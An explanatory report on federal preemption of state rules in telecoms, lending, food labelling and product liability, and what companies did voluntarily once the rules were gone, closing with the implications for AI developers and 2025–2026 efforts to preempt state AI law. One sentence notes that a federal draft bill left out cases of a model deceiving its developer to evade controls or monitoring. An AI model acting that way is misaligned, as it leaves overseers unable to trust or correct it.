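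### Internet calls that could not reach 911

The second case involved safety. Around 2003, companies such as Vonage began selling phone service that worked over any broadband connection. An ordinary landline is tied to a building, so the emergency network can send a 911 call to the nearest call centre and show the operator the caller's address. An internet phone with a New York number might be in Texas, and the provider had no reliable way to know where it was.

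In December 2003 the Voice on the Net Coalition, which represented internet calling companies, made an agreement with the National Emergency Number Association, an organisation of 911 professionals. Companies selling phones that looked and worked like ordinary ones would provide some access to emergency services within three to six months, and would warn customers until then. A company could send emergency calls to the ten-digit number of a call centre's office instead of to its emergency lines, so the operator saw no address and the phone might ring unanswered at night. The two groups would then work towards proper connections. In their announcement, carried by Government Technology, they praised the ability of industry and public safety officials to work together "on a voluntary basis".

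Minnesota had already tried to go further.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2003 | Minnesota orders Vonage to follow its telephone rules, including an approved 911 plan |
| October 2003 | A federal court blocks the order |
| December 2003 | The industry and the 911 association sign their voluntary agreement |
| November 9, 2004 | The FCC overrides Minnesota's order and says it would do the same to similar state rules |
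| February 2, 2005 | Robbers shoot a couple in Houston, and their daughter cannot reach 911 through Vonage |
| March 22, 2005 | Texas sues Vonage for deceptive marketing |
| May 19, 2005 | The FCC makes 911 service compulsory for internet calling companies |
| November 28, 2005 | Deadline for providing the service |

The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004) explained that a company could not separate internet calls within Minnesota from calls across state lines, so a state rule would in effect govern the whole country. Vonage, which had more than 275,000 subscribers, said it had no practicable way to comply with Minnesota's 911 condition because it could not locate callers accurately enough and, in some areas, the local phone company had not given it access to the lines that carry emergency calls. Because Minnesota required a 911 plan before a company could do business there, the FCC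 treated the requirement as a barrier to entry and blocked it along with the state's other requirements.

The FCC put no 911 rule in its place. It wrote that it would "fully expect" Vonage to keep developing emergency calling while it considered federal rules. It had some grounds for optimism, because Vonage had just completed a trial in Rhode Island that delivered the caller's location and number to emergency staff, and the FCC noted that Rhode Island had not tried to regulate the service. But Rhode Island is small and handles its 911 calls centrally, so it is far easier to connect than a state with hundreds of call centres. The FCC also relied on an order from a federal judge, who had blocked New York's rules for Vonage but told the company to keep its existing 911 service and make good-faith efforts to join workshops on improving it. The FCC reasoned that this order covered the whole country,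 since Vonage could not treat New York calls differently.

Vonage offered a version of 911 to all its customers, but they had to activate it. Many did not know this, or assumed that a phone with a dial tone could reach the police. According to *Texas Sues Vonage After Crime Victim Unable to Call 911* (Davidson and Doyle, 2005), the Houston family had not specifically requested the service. Firehouse reported that the daughter heard a recording telling her to dial 911 from another telephone. Both parents survived, but after the robbers fled it took her ten minutes to reach a phone at a neighbour's house.

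Another Vonage customer, in Florida, reached a recording when she called for help for her sick baby, and she said the baby died because of the delay. Next TV's *FCC Mandates Workable VOIP E911* described a series of witnesses who told the FCC about children dying and relatives put at risk. Nobody tested whether a working call would have saved the Florida child, and the public record contains individual cases but no count of failed calls.

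The FCC's override was not the immediate cause of the Houston failure. It displaced Minnesota's requirement, which a court had already blocked more than a year earlier, and ruled out similar orders from other states while companies worked at their own pace. In the month of the shooting, the emergency number association changed its position. Urgent Communications' *NENA calls 10-digit PSAP calls unacceptable* reported that the association's board now rejected sending calls from fixed locations to office lines because companies could readily provide something better. The December 2003 agreement had allowed this practice. Two months before the board's change, the industry had announced "significant progress" on 911 in a survey of its members, so the two partners to the agreement now judged the same work quite differently.

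Texas could sue Vonage under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act because the FCC had said that it was not ruling on states' general laws against fraud and misleading advertising. The suit accused Vonage of failing to tell customers that 911 dialling was not automatic, as UPI (2005) reported. Michigan's attorney general threatened a similar suit. But Vonage could have answered a deception claim with a larger warning, without connecting any more 911 calls, so consumer law was a weak substitute for a safety rule.

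The binding federal rule came just over six months after the override and fifteen weeks after the shooting. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) required any service that could both make calls to and receive calls from the ordinary phone network to include 911 as a standard feature. Companies had to send each emergency call over the dedicated 911 network with a callback number and the customer's registered address. Customers who took the phone elsewhere had to update the address themselves, because the FCC left automatic location for a later rule. The agency also refused to protect providers from state-law injury claims over their 911 service.

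The technology was already spreading by the time of the rule. 8x8, a smaller rival of Vonage, had announced 911 service in 2,024 local calling areas across 43 states, using another company's connections. Cable companies had even less left to do. Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements* (2005) noted that the cable industry's technical standard for internet calling already supported full 911 service. Voluntary work had therefore produced usable systems, with the most progress at companies whose phones stayed in one place, but it had not made 911 work by default for every company's customers.

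AT&T warned beforehand that the 120-day deadline might force it to cut off customers it could not connect to 911 in time, according to RCR Wireless News' *Wireless had years to deploy E911, VoIP to be given 120 days*. In November 2005 the FCC said that companies need not disconnect existing customers, but that it expected them to stop selling the service wherever 911 did not work, according to InternetNews' *Court*. A federal appeals court upheld the deadline in December 2006, and another upheld the override of Minnesota's rules in 2007. Congress wrote the 911 duty into a statute in 2008.

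The regulatory gap was short mainly because the FCC could fill it. The agency had claimed authority over internet calling for itself, opened a proceeding on it months before overriding Minnesota, and imposed 911 rules on mobile phones in the 1990s. Its new chairman, Kevin Martin, wanted to act, and failed emergency calls were easy for the public to understand. If a legislature blocked state rules without leaving any agency the power to write federal ones, a similar accident could still create demand for a rule, but a new statute would take much longer than fifteen weeks.

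### Net neutrality after the repeal

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband provider should treat all internet traffic alike. In 2015 the FCC banned providers from blocking lawful content, slowing it down (throttling) or charging websites for faster delivery (paid prioritisation). A new FCC majority voted on December 14, 2017 to repeal those rules, effective June 11, 2018. It also barred states from adopting similar rules.

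The repeal relied openly on voluntary practice. Providers had to publish how they managed traffic, and the FCC pointed to promises large companies had made. The FTC could then hold each company to whatever it had chosen to say.

Some companies promised less than before. Until April 2017, Comcast's website stated that it did not prioritise internet traffic or create paid fast lanes. When the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, announced his plan for the repeal that month, Comcast replaced this with a statement that it did not block, slow down or discriminate against lawful content. It later said that it had no plans for paid prioritisation, which is not a commitment to avoid it. In May, cable companies ran a joint advertisement promising not to block or throttle, which also did not mention fast lanes. AT&T promised not to throttle traffic based on its content and not to discriminate "unfairly", which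 left AT&T to decide what was unfair.

No large provider is publicly known to have sold a fast lane, the practice critics most feared, after the wording was weakened. Providers may have seen little profit in it. They also had reasons to wait, since states were passing laws, advocates were suing and a future FCC might restore the rules.

### What the speed tests found

Throttling is easier to measure. Wehe, a phone app built by researchers at Northeastern University and other institutions, plays back recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube, then plays it again with the contents altered so that network equipment cannot recognise them. If the recognisable version runs consistently slower, the carrier is probably slowing that service in particular. Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, analysed 1,045,413 tests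 from 126,249 users in 183 countries and regions between January 2018 and January 2019. The period covers almost five months before the repeal took effect and more than seven months after.

| Carrier | Limit on the video services it slowed (megabits per second) | Tests | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 2 or 4 | 69,016 | None found |
| AT&T | 1.5 | 46,013 | None found |
| T-Mobile | 1.5, for some services only after a fast start | 39,820 | Began to slow Vimeo after November 2018, and a few YouTube tests ran at 2 in January 2019 |
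| Sprint | 2 | 35,295 | Stopped slowing Skype video calls in autumn 2018 |

Nearly every large American mobile carrier throttled video, and all that did had started before June 2018. Most policies stayed the same all year. Large home broadband providers such as Comcast did not appear to throttle by content at all. Most of the throttling found on Wi-Fi in North America was by satellite and other long-distance wireless companies.

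These results do not support the prediction that the repeal would set off a wave of throttling, but they also do not show that companies held themselves to the old rules. David Choffnes, who led the project, said of mobile carriers, "We didn't have net neutrality even before the rules changed" (Common Dreams, 2018). Some of the throttling may have been legal even under the old rules, which allowed reasonable network management and let the FCC judge some data plans case by case. Because testing began a month after the vote to repeal, it could not distinguish carriers that had started throttling in expectation of the repeal from those that had done so earlier, although T-Mobile, for one, had been slowing video since 2015.

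Network congestion does not explain the pattern well. If carriers throttled to keep busy networks running, they should have done so more during the day. Li and colleagues could compare day and night for 71 combinations of carrier and service, and found no difference in 60. Seven others with enough tests showed less throttling at busy times. When the researchers streamed video through encrypted connections that hid its contents from the carrier, YouTube and Netflix generally ran faster and in higher resolution. But customers did not always lose much, because Netflix and Amazon limited picture quality on phones by default.

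Carriers treated services unevenly. T-Mobile let the first seven megabytes of a Netflix video through at full speed but slowed YouTube from the start. When the researchers asked Sprint about Skype, it replied that it did not single out any content provider, according to the project's own summary, Wehe (2018). The tests contradicted that, and the throttling of Skype ended around the time of the inquiry. Sprint may have stopped for other reasons, but the timing fits the finding from industrial plants that companies behave better when monitored.

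The tests also show how much a company can still do under a pledge. AT&T had promised not to throttle traffic based on its content, yet its network recognised YouTube video and limited it to 1.5 megabits per second. AT&T said in its defence that customers could turn the feature off, but it was on by default in the prepaid plan the researchers bought.

State law made no visible difference in the first year either. Washington's net neutrality law took effect in June 2018, but Li and colleagues found no lasting differences between states. In France, where such throttling is illegal, they ran many tests and found no throttling on any mobile network. The contrast suggests that companies respond to a rule when they expect a regulator to enforce it, and in 2018 few American carriers had reason to expect a state to enforce one.

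### Firefighters and a court ruling

In the summer of 2018, Verizon slowed the Santa Clara County fire department's data service while its crews fought one of the largest wildfires in California's history. The department had used up the high-speed allowance on a plan sold as unlimited, and its connection fell to about one two-hundredth of normal speed. Verizon had a voluntary practice of lifting such limits in emergencies, but its staff told the department to buy a more expensive plan. The company apologised, called this a customer service mistake and removed the limits for emergency workers on the West Coast.

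The old federal rules probably did not forbid a data limit that applied regardless of content, but they had let the department complain to a federal agency. In 2019, after this single publicised failure, California made it illegal for mobile providers to slow an emergency agency's service in this way during a disaster. The law turned a company's unwritten practice into a requirement, and the FCC's ban on state rules might have prevented it if the ban had survived.

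In *Mozilla v. FCC*, decided on October 1, 2019, a federal appeals court struck down the ban on state laws but upheld most of the repeal. The FCC had justified the repeal by classifying broadband as a service over which it had little power. The court held that an agency cannot override the states in an area it lacks the power to regulate. It also told the FCC to reconsider how the repeal affected public safety, partly because of the firefighters' experience.

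The ban therefore lasted less than sixteen months after it took effect, and states had not obeyed it. Washington, Oregon and California passed net neutrality laws in 2018, and the governors of Montana and New York required internet companies that wanted state contracts to follow net neutrality. California agreed to delay its law while the courts decided. Providers faced something closer to contested preemption than to a settled absence of regulation, and a pledge was an easy way to avoid giving more states a reason to legislate.

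### One state's law, applied nationwide

California could begin enforcing its law in March 2021, after a federal judge refused to block it. Within weeks AT&T ended a programme that let websites pay to be exempt from customers' monthly data allowances, and that also exempted AT&T's own video service, HBO Max. The FCC had concluded in January 2017 that such arrangements probably harmed competition, but a new chairman dropped the inquiry a few weeks later.

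AT&T ended the programme everywhere, not just in California, arguing that the internet does not stop at state borders. The Los Angeles Times' *California’s net neutrality law just cost AT&T wireless customers* (2021) called the change good for competition but acknowledged that customers who lost free streaming might disagree. No earlier pledge had ended the programme, and none of the large pledges covered it.

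AT&T's explanation served its interests by suggesting that one state was dictating terms to the rest and that Congress should step in. Supporters of the law disputed that explanation. Ars Technica asked AT&T whether it followed all of California's rules nationwide, and the company declined to answer (*ISPs fear wave of state laws after New York’s $15 broadband mandate*, 2025).

In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused to block California's law in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, noted that the providers could still try to prove at trial that the law reached too far beyond California, but they dropped the case that May. Federal policy has since reversed twice. In April 2024 the FCC voted to restore federal net neutrality rules. On January 2, 2025, another appeals court struck them down, holding that federal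 law does not let the agency regulate broadband as it regulates telephone service. The groups defending the rules decided that August not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

The 2025 ruling removed the federal net neutrality rules but not the state ones. By the reasoning of *Mozilla*, if the FCC cannot impose such rules, it also cannot bar states from imposing them, and only Congress could. Providers now have no general federal duty of net neutrality, but those serving California and several other states must follow state rules.

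Some companies would rather leave a market than accept a state's terms. New York passed a law in 2021 requiring providers to offer low-income households broadband for $15 a month. A court blocked it that June, but an appeals court revived it in 2024, and in January 2025 AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state. It kept the service elsewhere without extending the discount to other states. When AT&T ended its sponsored data scheme, by contrast, it did so in other states too. That had cost it only some revenue from websites, while cheap broadband for low-income households would have meant a lasting loss.

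### A promise not to sell browsing histories

In October 2016 the FCC adopted rules that would have required broadband providers to get a customer's permission before using or sharing sensitive information, including browsing history. Congress cancelled the rules the following spring, before the main provisions took effect, and barred the agency from issuing substantially similar ones. Congress did not bar states from acting, so this was a gap in federal regulation without preemption.

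In January 2017, while Congress was considering the repeal, the main trade associations and many large providers published privacy principles. They promised to explain what data they collected, offer customers choices, protect the data and tell customers about breaches. They also promised to ask permission before using sensitive data, but they followed the FTC's narrower view of what was sensitive, which did not automatically include browsing history. After the repeal passed, Comcast, Verizon and AT&T each said publicly that they did not sell individual customers' browsing histories.

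In 2019 the FTC ordered the six largest internet providers and three affiliated advertising companies to hand over details of their data practices. *A Look At What ISPs Know About You* (2021), the resulting FTC staff report, found that providers commonly collected more data than they needed to run their services and used it for advertising. Several combined browsing data with information from other products, and some grouped customers by traits such as race or sexual orientation. Several that promised not to sell personal data still let others use it or profited from it in other ways, and explained this only in fine print. Many offered choices that customers would struggle to find or understand.

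So the companies could keep the promise as worded while customers lost much of the protection they probably thought it gave. The report has limits as a test of the 2017 pledge. The Record observed that the report does not identify what each company did, so nobody can match a practice to a particular company's promise. Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Report Puts Spotlight Back on ISP Data Collection* added that the six companies may not represent all providers. There was also no comparable study from before the repeal, so it is unclear whether conduct had worsened or had always been like this.

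Mobile carriers had more trouble keeping a simpler promise, to stop selling customers' locations to data brokers. The four largest made it in June 2018, after reports that police had used a commercial service to track phones without a warrant. Seven months later, a journalist paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone on T-Mobile's network. The carriers ended the sales over the following months, under scrutiny by the press and Congress. In 2024 the FCC fined them nearly $200 million under a telephone privacy statute that had applied all along, and they challenged the fines in court.

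Congress had left states free to act, and in 2019 Maine passed a law that requires broadband providers to get a customer's permission before using, selling or sharing personal data, including browsing history. The cancelled federal rules would have required much the same. Providers whose associations had endorsed customer choice in 2017 sued to block the law, arguing in part that it conflicted with federal policy. A judge rejected that argument in July 2020, and the industry dropped the suit in 2022.

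## What do comparisons of preempted and non-preempted companies show?

When a law frees some companies and leaves similar ones covered, researchers can measure how much each group changed and attribute the difference to the law. Nobody knows how internet providers would have handled customers' data if the federal privacy rules had survived, because Congress freed all of them at once. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care code also compared two groups, but companies chose whether to join, so the groups may have differed in how much they cared about safety. That is less likely with preemption, because Congress, an agency or a court mostly decides who is covered.

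In some industries preemption removed state rules, and in others it removed injury suits.

| Industry | What companies lost | Who lost it | Who did not | Federal oversight that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, 2004 | State rules on abusive loans | National banks and their subsidiaries | Independent mortgage companies | Bank examinations and non-binding guidance |
| Food labels, 2016 | Vermont's labelling rule | All food companies selling there | Nobody | A weaker labelling rule, compulsory from 2022 |
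| Medical devices, 2008 | Many injury suits | Makers of devices with full FDA approval | Makers of devices with a lighter review | FDA approval |
| Light aircraft, 1994 | Injury suits over planes more than 18 years old | Makers of small planes | The same makers, for newer planes | Federal aviation safety rules |

### Banks freed from state lending laws

North Carolina passed the first state law against abusive home loans in 1999, and many states followed. The laws restricted features such as large final payments and penalties for early repayment, and some required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the loan. In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these laws. Independent mortgage companies, which do not take deposits, still had to obey them.

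In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) studied about 1.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2006. They recorded which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and adjusted for credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, local house prices and unemployment.

Their calculation is easiest to follow for fixed-rate refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces one mortgage with another. Before the exemption, national banks' loans had 35% lower odds of default in states with a strong law than in states without one. Afterwards the odds were only 14% lower, so the relative odds had risen from 0.65 to 0.86, or about 32%. But lending standards were falling across the market, and the same ratio rose by about 10% for the independent companies' loans. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves a rise of 20%, which is the estimated effect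 of preemption.

The estimated increase in default risk from preemption was 20% for fixed-rate refinancing loans, both for those made in 2004 and for those made in 2005 and 2006. For adjustable-rate refinancing, it was about 1% in 2004 and zero afterwards. The banks' home purchase loans did no worse than the independent companies'. Ding and colleagues suggest that state laws placed fewer limits on purchase loans, so preemption removed less. That does not explain the adjustable-rate result, since the state laws covered both kinds of refinancing. The finding that preemption raised the risk of default therefore rests mainly on fixed-rate refinancing, one of the four kinds of loan compared.

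The banks' choice of products supports this. In fixed-rate refinancing, the odds that a national bank's loan had risky features rose by about half in states with strong laws, relative to its loans elsewhere. The comparable rise for independent companies was 18%. These figures are not adjusted for differences between borrowers.

After 2004, banks' loans in states with strong laws still defaulted less often than their loans in other states. Some lenders may have kept their old, stricter procedures, but those states may also have had stronger housing markets in ways the researchers could not measure.

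Some companies also changed groups, which is the study's main weakness as a test of how companies behave. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the exemption, and national banks bought independent lenders. In the states with strong laws, lenders exempt from state law made 16% of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46% in 2007. Part of the measured change may therefore reflect risky lenders gaining the federal exemption rather than careful banks taking more risks. The sample also includes only loans that lenders had sold to investors and that were still open in December 2006, so it misses loans that failed early.

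If competition from the exempt banks pushed independent rivals into looser lending, comparing the two groups makes preemption look less harmful than it was. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015) instead compares counties where national banks had a large share of the market with counties where they had a small share, treating the 2004 exemption as an event that expanded lending.

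Some lenders may also have acted before the exemption. Ding and colleagues cite researchers who found that subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit) moved from other lenders to banks after North Carolina's 1999 law. Those researchers suspected that banks expected federal regulators to override the law eventually.

### Labels that outlasted the rule

Vermont's law on genetically modified food, signed in May 2014, gave companies until July 1, 2016 to label products in which more than 0.9% of the ingredients by weight were genetically modified. The fine was up to $1,000 a day for each product. Food companies sued, lost an early ruling and asked Congress to override the law.

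Campbell's announced in January 2016 that it would label GMOs in its products nationwide. In March a bill to override Vermont's labelling law failed in the Senate, and within days General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced nationwide labelling too. General Mills said that labelling for a single state would raise its costs significantly, according to MPR News' *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (2016). Other companies, including Coca-Cola, withheld products from Vermont instead, and one supermarket chain expected to lose more than 3,000 items.

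The federal override became law on July 29, but the standard that replaced Vermont's did not become fully mandatory until January 2022, so for more than five years no state or federal law required a label. Vermont's attorney general stopped enforcing the state law and said he hoped companies would keep labelling because it was "the right thing to do", according to Food Engineering.

The big brands kept their GMO labels, at least for a while. Campbell's and Mars said they would keep them for the time being, according to Consumerist's *Grocery Association To Vermont Stores* (2016). A labelling campaigner quoted in World Grain's *U.S. president signs GMO labeling bill into law* added Dannon to the list. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) found that the major cereal brands' labels, which first appeared in April 2016, remained through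 at least the end of 2017, when its data stop, about seventeen months after the override.

Keeping the label was cheap because companies had already paid to redesign their packages, and removing it would have meant another redesign before the federal standard arrived. The label was also inconspicuous, and companies did little to advertise it. Adalja and colleagues compared Vermont with Maine counties that had similar buying patterns and found no effect on cereal sales.

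Soup may have been different. Thomas, Fan and Stevens (2020), in *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling*, compared Vermont stores with stores in other states and found that sales of Campbell's labelled soups fell during the month the law was in force, then only partly recovered. A grace period let stores sell old stock, so the researchers could not be sure which products carried labels that month.

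Both studies compared shoppers in different places. No food company stayed under a state rule after July 2016, so there is no evidence of whether the brands would have treated the label differently if Vermont had kept its law. The case shows that companies can keep a practice after the requirement ends, but a federal rule was pending at the time.

The state campaigns also helped a voluntary label run by the Non-GMO Project, a private certifier that verifies products made without genetically modified ingredients. New cereals with the label sold better where people were searching online for information about GMOs, and searches rose during state votes on labelling, whether or not the measure passed. Adalja and colleagues estimate that cereals introduced during those votes would have had a 29% smaller market share without the extra attention. Preemption that ends state campaigns may therefore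 remove some of the publicity that makes customers reward a voluntary practice. The estimate uses Google searches to measure local interest, and these are only a rough guide to what shoppers know.

### Device makers shielded from suits

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocks many injury suits over medical devices that have passed the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* includes claims over a device's design, testing, manufacturing and labelling among those blocked, to the extent that they would impose requirements different from the federal ones. A patient can still sue a company for breaking a state duty that matches an FDA requirement. Most new devices go through a quicker review instead, and suits over those can continue.

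Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared FDA approvals in product categories with high and low injury risk before and after the ruling. Approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to the others, as would be expected if fear of lawsuits had been holding companies back. Doctors also changed which treatments they gave, which Gentry and McMichael read as a response to liability moving from manufacturers to doctors.

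The rise in approvals could mean that companies grew less cautious about launching dangerous devices, or that they launched useful devices that the cost of lawsuits had kept off the market. Approval counts cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not measure how carefully a company tested each device or how many patients it harmed. The low-risk categories are also an imperfect comparison group, since the ruling depended on the type of FDA review and not on how dangerous the product was.

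The study is limited as evidence about voluntary practice because federal review still required testing. A company gained protection only after persuading the FDA that its device was reasonably safe and effective. The immunity even gives a company that can choose between reviews a reason to seek the harder one.

### Careful owners of old aircraft

Starting in the 1970s, makers of small planes faced many lawsuits, including some over planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most of their liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. Manufacturers were leaving the business, so pilots' associations lobbied for the law even though it limited their members' right to sue.

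Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 planes from the federal registry from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes that had lost coverage with planes that had not, controlling for age, model and year of manufacture. When a plane lost coverage, its yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that the published version puts the fall at 13.6%.

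An owner who can sue the manufacturer expects to recover part of the cost of a crash, and so gains less by preventing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash would cost an owner $100,000 and a suit would recover $40,000 on average. An extra inspection costs $800 and lowers the chance of a crash by one percentage point. An owner who can't sue saves an average of $1,000 in crash losses and pays for the inspection, while an owner who can sue saves only $600 and skips it.

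Owners and pilots seem to have responded in this way. Helland and Tabarrok found that they retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, when flying is more dangerous. Data on precautions such as inspections came from accident reports, in which careful pilots appear less often. Helland and Tabarrok therefore also looked at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In those crashes, planes without coverage were more likely to have had a recent inspection, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan.

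The law's effect on deaths is doubtful. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that it would have prevented about 58 deaths in a year like 1993, but they assumed that fatal accidents fell by the same proportion as other accidents. When they separated accidents by severity, they found a decline only in minor accidents, and they considered its size, nearly 100%, implausibly large. Owners who had nobody to sue may also have had less reason to report minor accidents.

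The study provides little evidence about how manufacturers behave. They had finished designing the planes years before the law passed, so they could not respond by making them less safe, which lets the study isolate the behaviour of owners. In the study's model, a manufacturer that expects no liability while it is still designing a product invests less in safety, and the combined effect could be more or fewer accidents. Manufacturers also remained liable for the first 18 years of every new plane, which left them a strong reason to design it well.

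Lawsuits can also reduce safety by making new products too expensive. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new light planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, and some bought kits to build their own, which crash more often. The ageing fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Part of that estimate depends on attributing the whole drop in sales to lawsuits, although high fuel prices and interest rates also hurt the market in those years.

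### What could carry over to AI developers

No federal statute yet preempts state AI law, so these comparisons can only suggest what a future one might do. The mortgage study is the most relevant because it followed companies that were no longer subject to state rules and could change their product immediately. Its most transferable lesson is that some companies will loosen a practice the law had required when doing so is profitable and other people bear much of the harm. An AI developer could face similar incentives if a safety test delayed a product and the danger fell mainly on outsiders.

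The 20% estimate itself should not carry over to AI. Lenders passed on much of the risk by selling these loans to investors, while a developer that runs its own model bears some of the damage to its reputation. Lenders could also come under federal preemption by changing charter, whereas a federal AI statute would probably cover every large developer at once, leaving researchers without a U.S. comparison group.

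State rules on AI developers have also tended to require less than the lending laws did. Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that most state proposals aimed at developers concerned transparency, such as publishing safety information, and did not dictate how to build a model. Such proposals resemble Vermont's label more than a ban on certain loans. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that developing a model is expensive while serving one more customer is cheap, which favours a single version for the whole country, as it did for packaged cereal. A developer that already publishes a safety report to satisfy one state might therefore keep publishing it after preemption, though expensive testing that customers never see would be easier to drop.

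The medical device result depends on a federal approval process that AI developers do not have. If Congress blocked injury suits without creating one, developers would be protected without first proving anything to a regulator. The sensitivity to lawsuits may still carry over. A developer that could no longer be sued might release riskier products, whether or not they were useful.

Aircraft owners could prevent many accidents themselves, and they suffered when they failed. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and its users have plenty of safety information, so people elsewhere may not respond similarly. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that an AI model made easier has no control over the model and may never have used it. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system can test it, and might do so more thoroughly if it could not recover its losses from the developer.

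A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also keep changing it, for better or worse, unlike the manufacturer of a plane built in 1970. Models whose files anyone can download are more like the old planes, because the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. Even then, removing the developer's liability would affect how carefully it tested its next release.

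## Has state AI law been preempted, and what still binds AI developers?

Federal law has not displaced state AI safety law. Congress has passed no statute that does so, and by the end of November 2026 the administration's attempts to displace state law without one had produced no court ruling. The largest developers are therefore still subject to California and European Union law. Since June 2026, federal officials have also been deciding when some models may go on sale, although no licensing law exists.

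### Attempts to override the states

In its March 2025 suggestions for the White House's national AI plan, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed that companies that voluntarily shared data and models with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The effect on safety practice would have depended on the terms. If companies lost that relief whenever they stopped sharing, they would have had a lasting reason to continue. If Congress had simply overridden state laws for everyone, companies would have had the relief whether or not they shared. That August, OpenAI made a related proposal to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

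| Date | Event | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws | None |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | None directly, but some states may lose federal money |
| January 2026 | The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | None |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for federal legislation | None |
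| April 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues Colorado, and the Justice Department joins the case | No ruling |
| May 14, 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act | The state loosens its own law |
| July 1, 2026 | The FTC seeks comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws | None |

The 2025 moratorium set no requirements for companies in return. Its sponsors put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority only if every provision concerns the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that worries about that rule led the Senate Commerce Committee to tie the moratorium to broadband money.

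After the Senate dropped the moratorium, the administration turned to measures that don't need a vote in Congress. In the December order, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of the broadband programme that pays for things other than building networks. The funding threat applies to state governments, not companies.

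In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. It also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. Together, the two requests would have come close to preempting state rules on model development without replacing them.

Colorado is the one state that changed its law during a federal challenge. Its 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that helped decide on jobs, loans or housing. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which is a different claim from preemption. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with one that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new version removes "many important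 safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado had already postponed the act once and its governor, Jared Polis, had voiced doubts when he signed it. Because the act dealt with discrimination, replacing it changed little for companies' work on catastrophic risks.

In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the FTC proposed a bolder theory, under which federal law would override an act like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a company that relied on it to ignore a state rule would risk a court disagreeing.

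### From a ceiling to a floor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI.

Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that Congress would copy their main duties into federal law and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*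 (2026) that the draft could preempt all three states' laws.

The federal draft also differed from the state laws it copied, and would have expanded some of their protections and dropped others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted a wider range of harms as catastrophic, because the deaths or damage did not have to come from a single incident. Its definition of a reportable safety incident did not require actual harm, but it omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

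The draft offered no binding substitute for two other California laws. One requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The other requires large AI services to mark the images, audio and video they generate. Trahan's office proposed to limit transparency duties to frontier developers and to replace compulsory marking with voluntary federal standards. This would have left a regulatory gap on training data for smaller developers and on marking AI-generated media for all companies.

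By December the leading bills had given up on overriding stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main demands on frontier developers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Published safety plans, audits and continuing checks by licensed private verifiers | Bars state laws on model development for three years |
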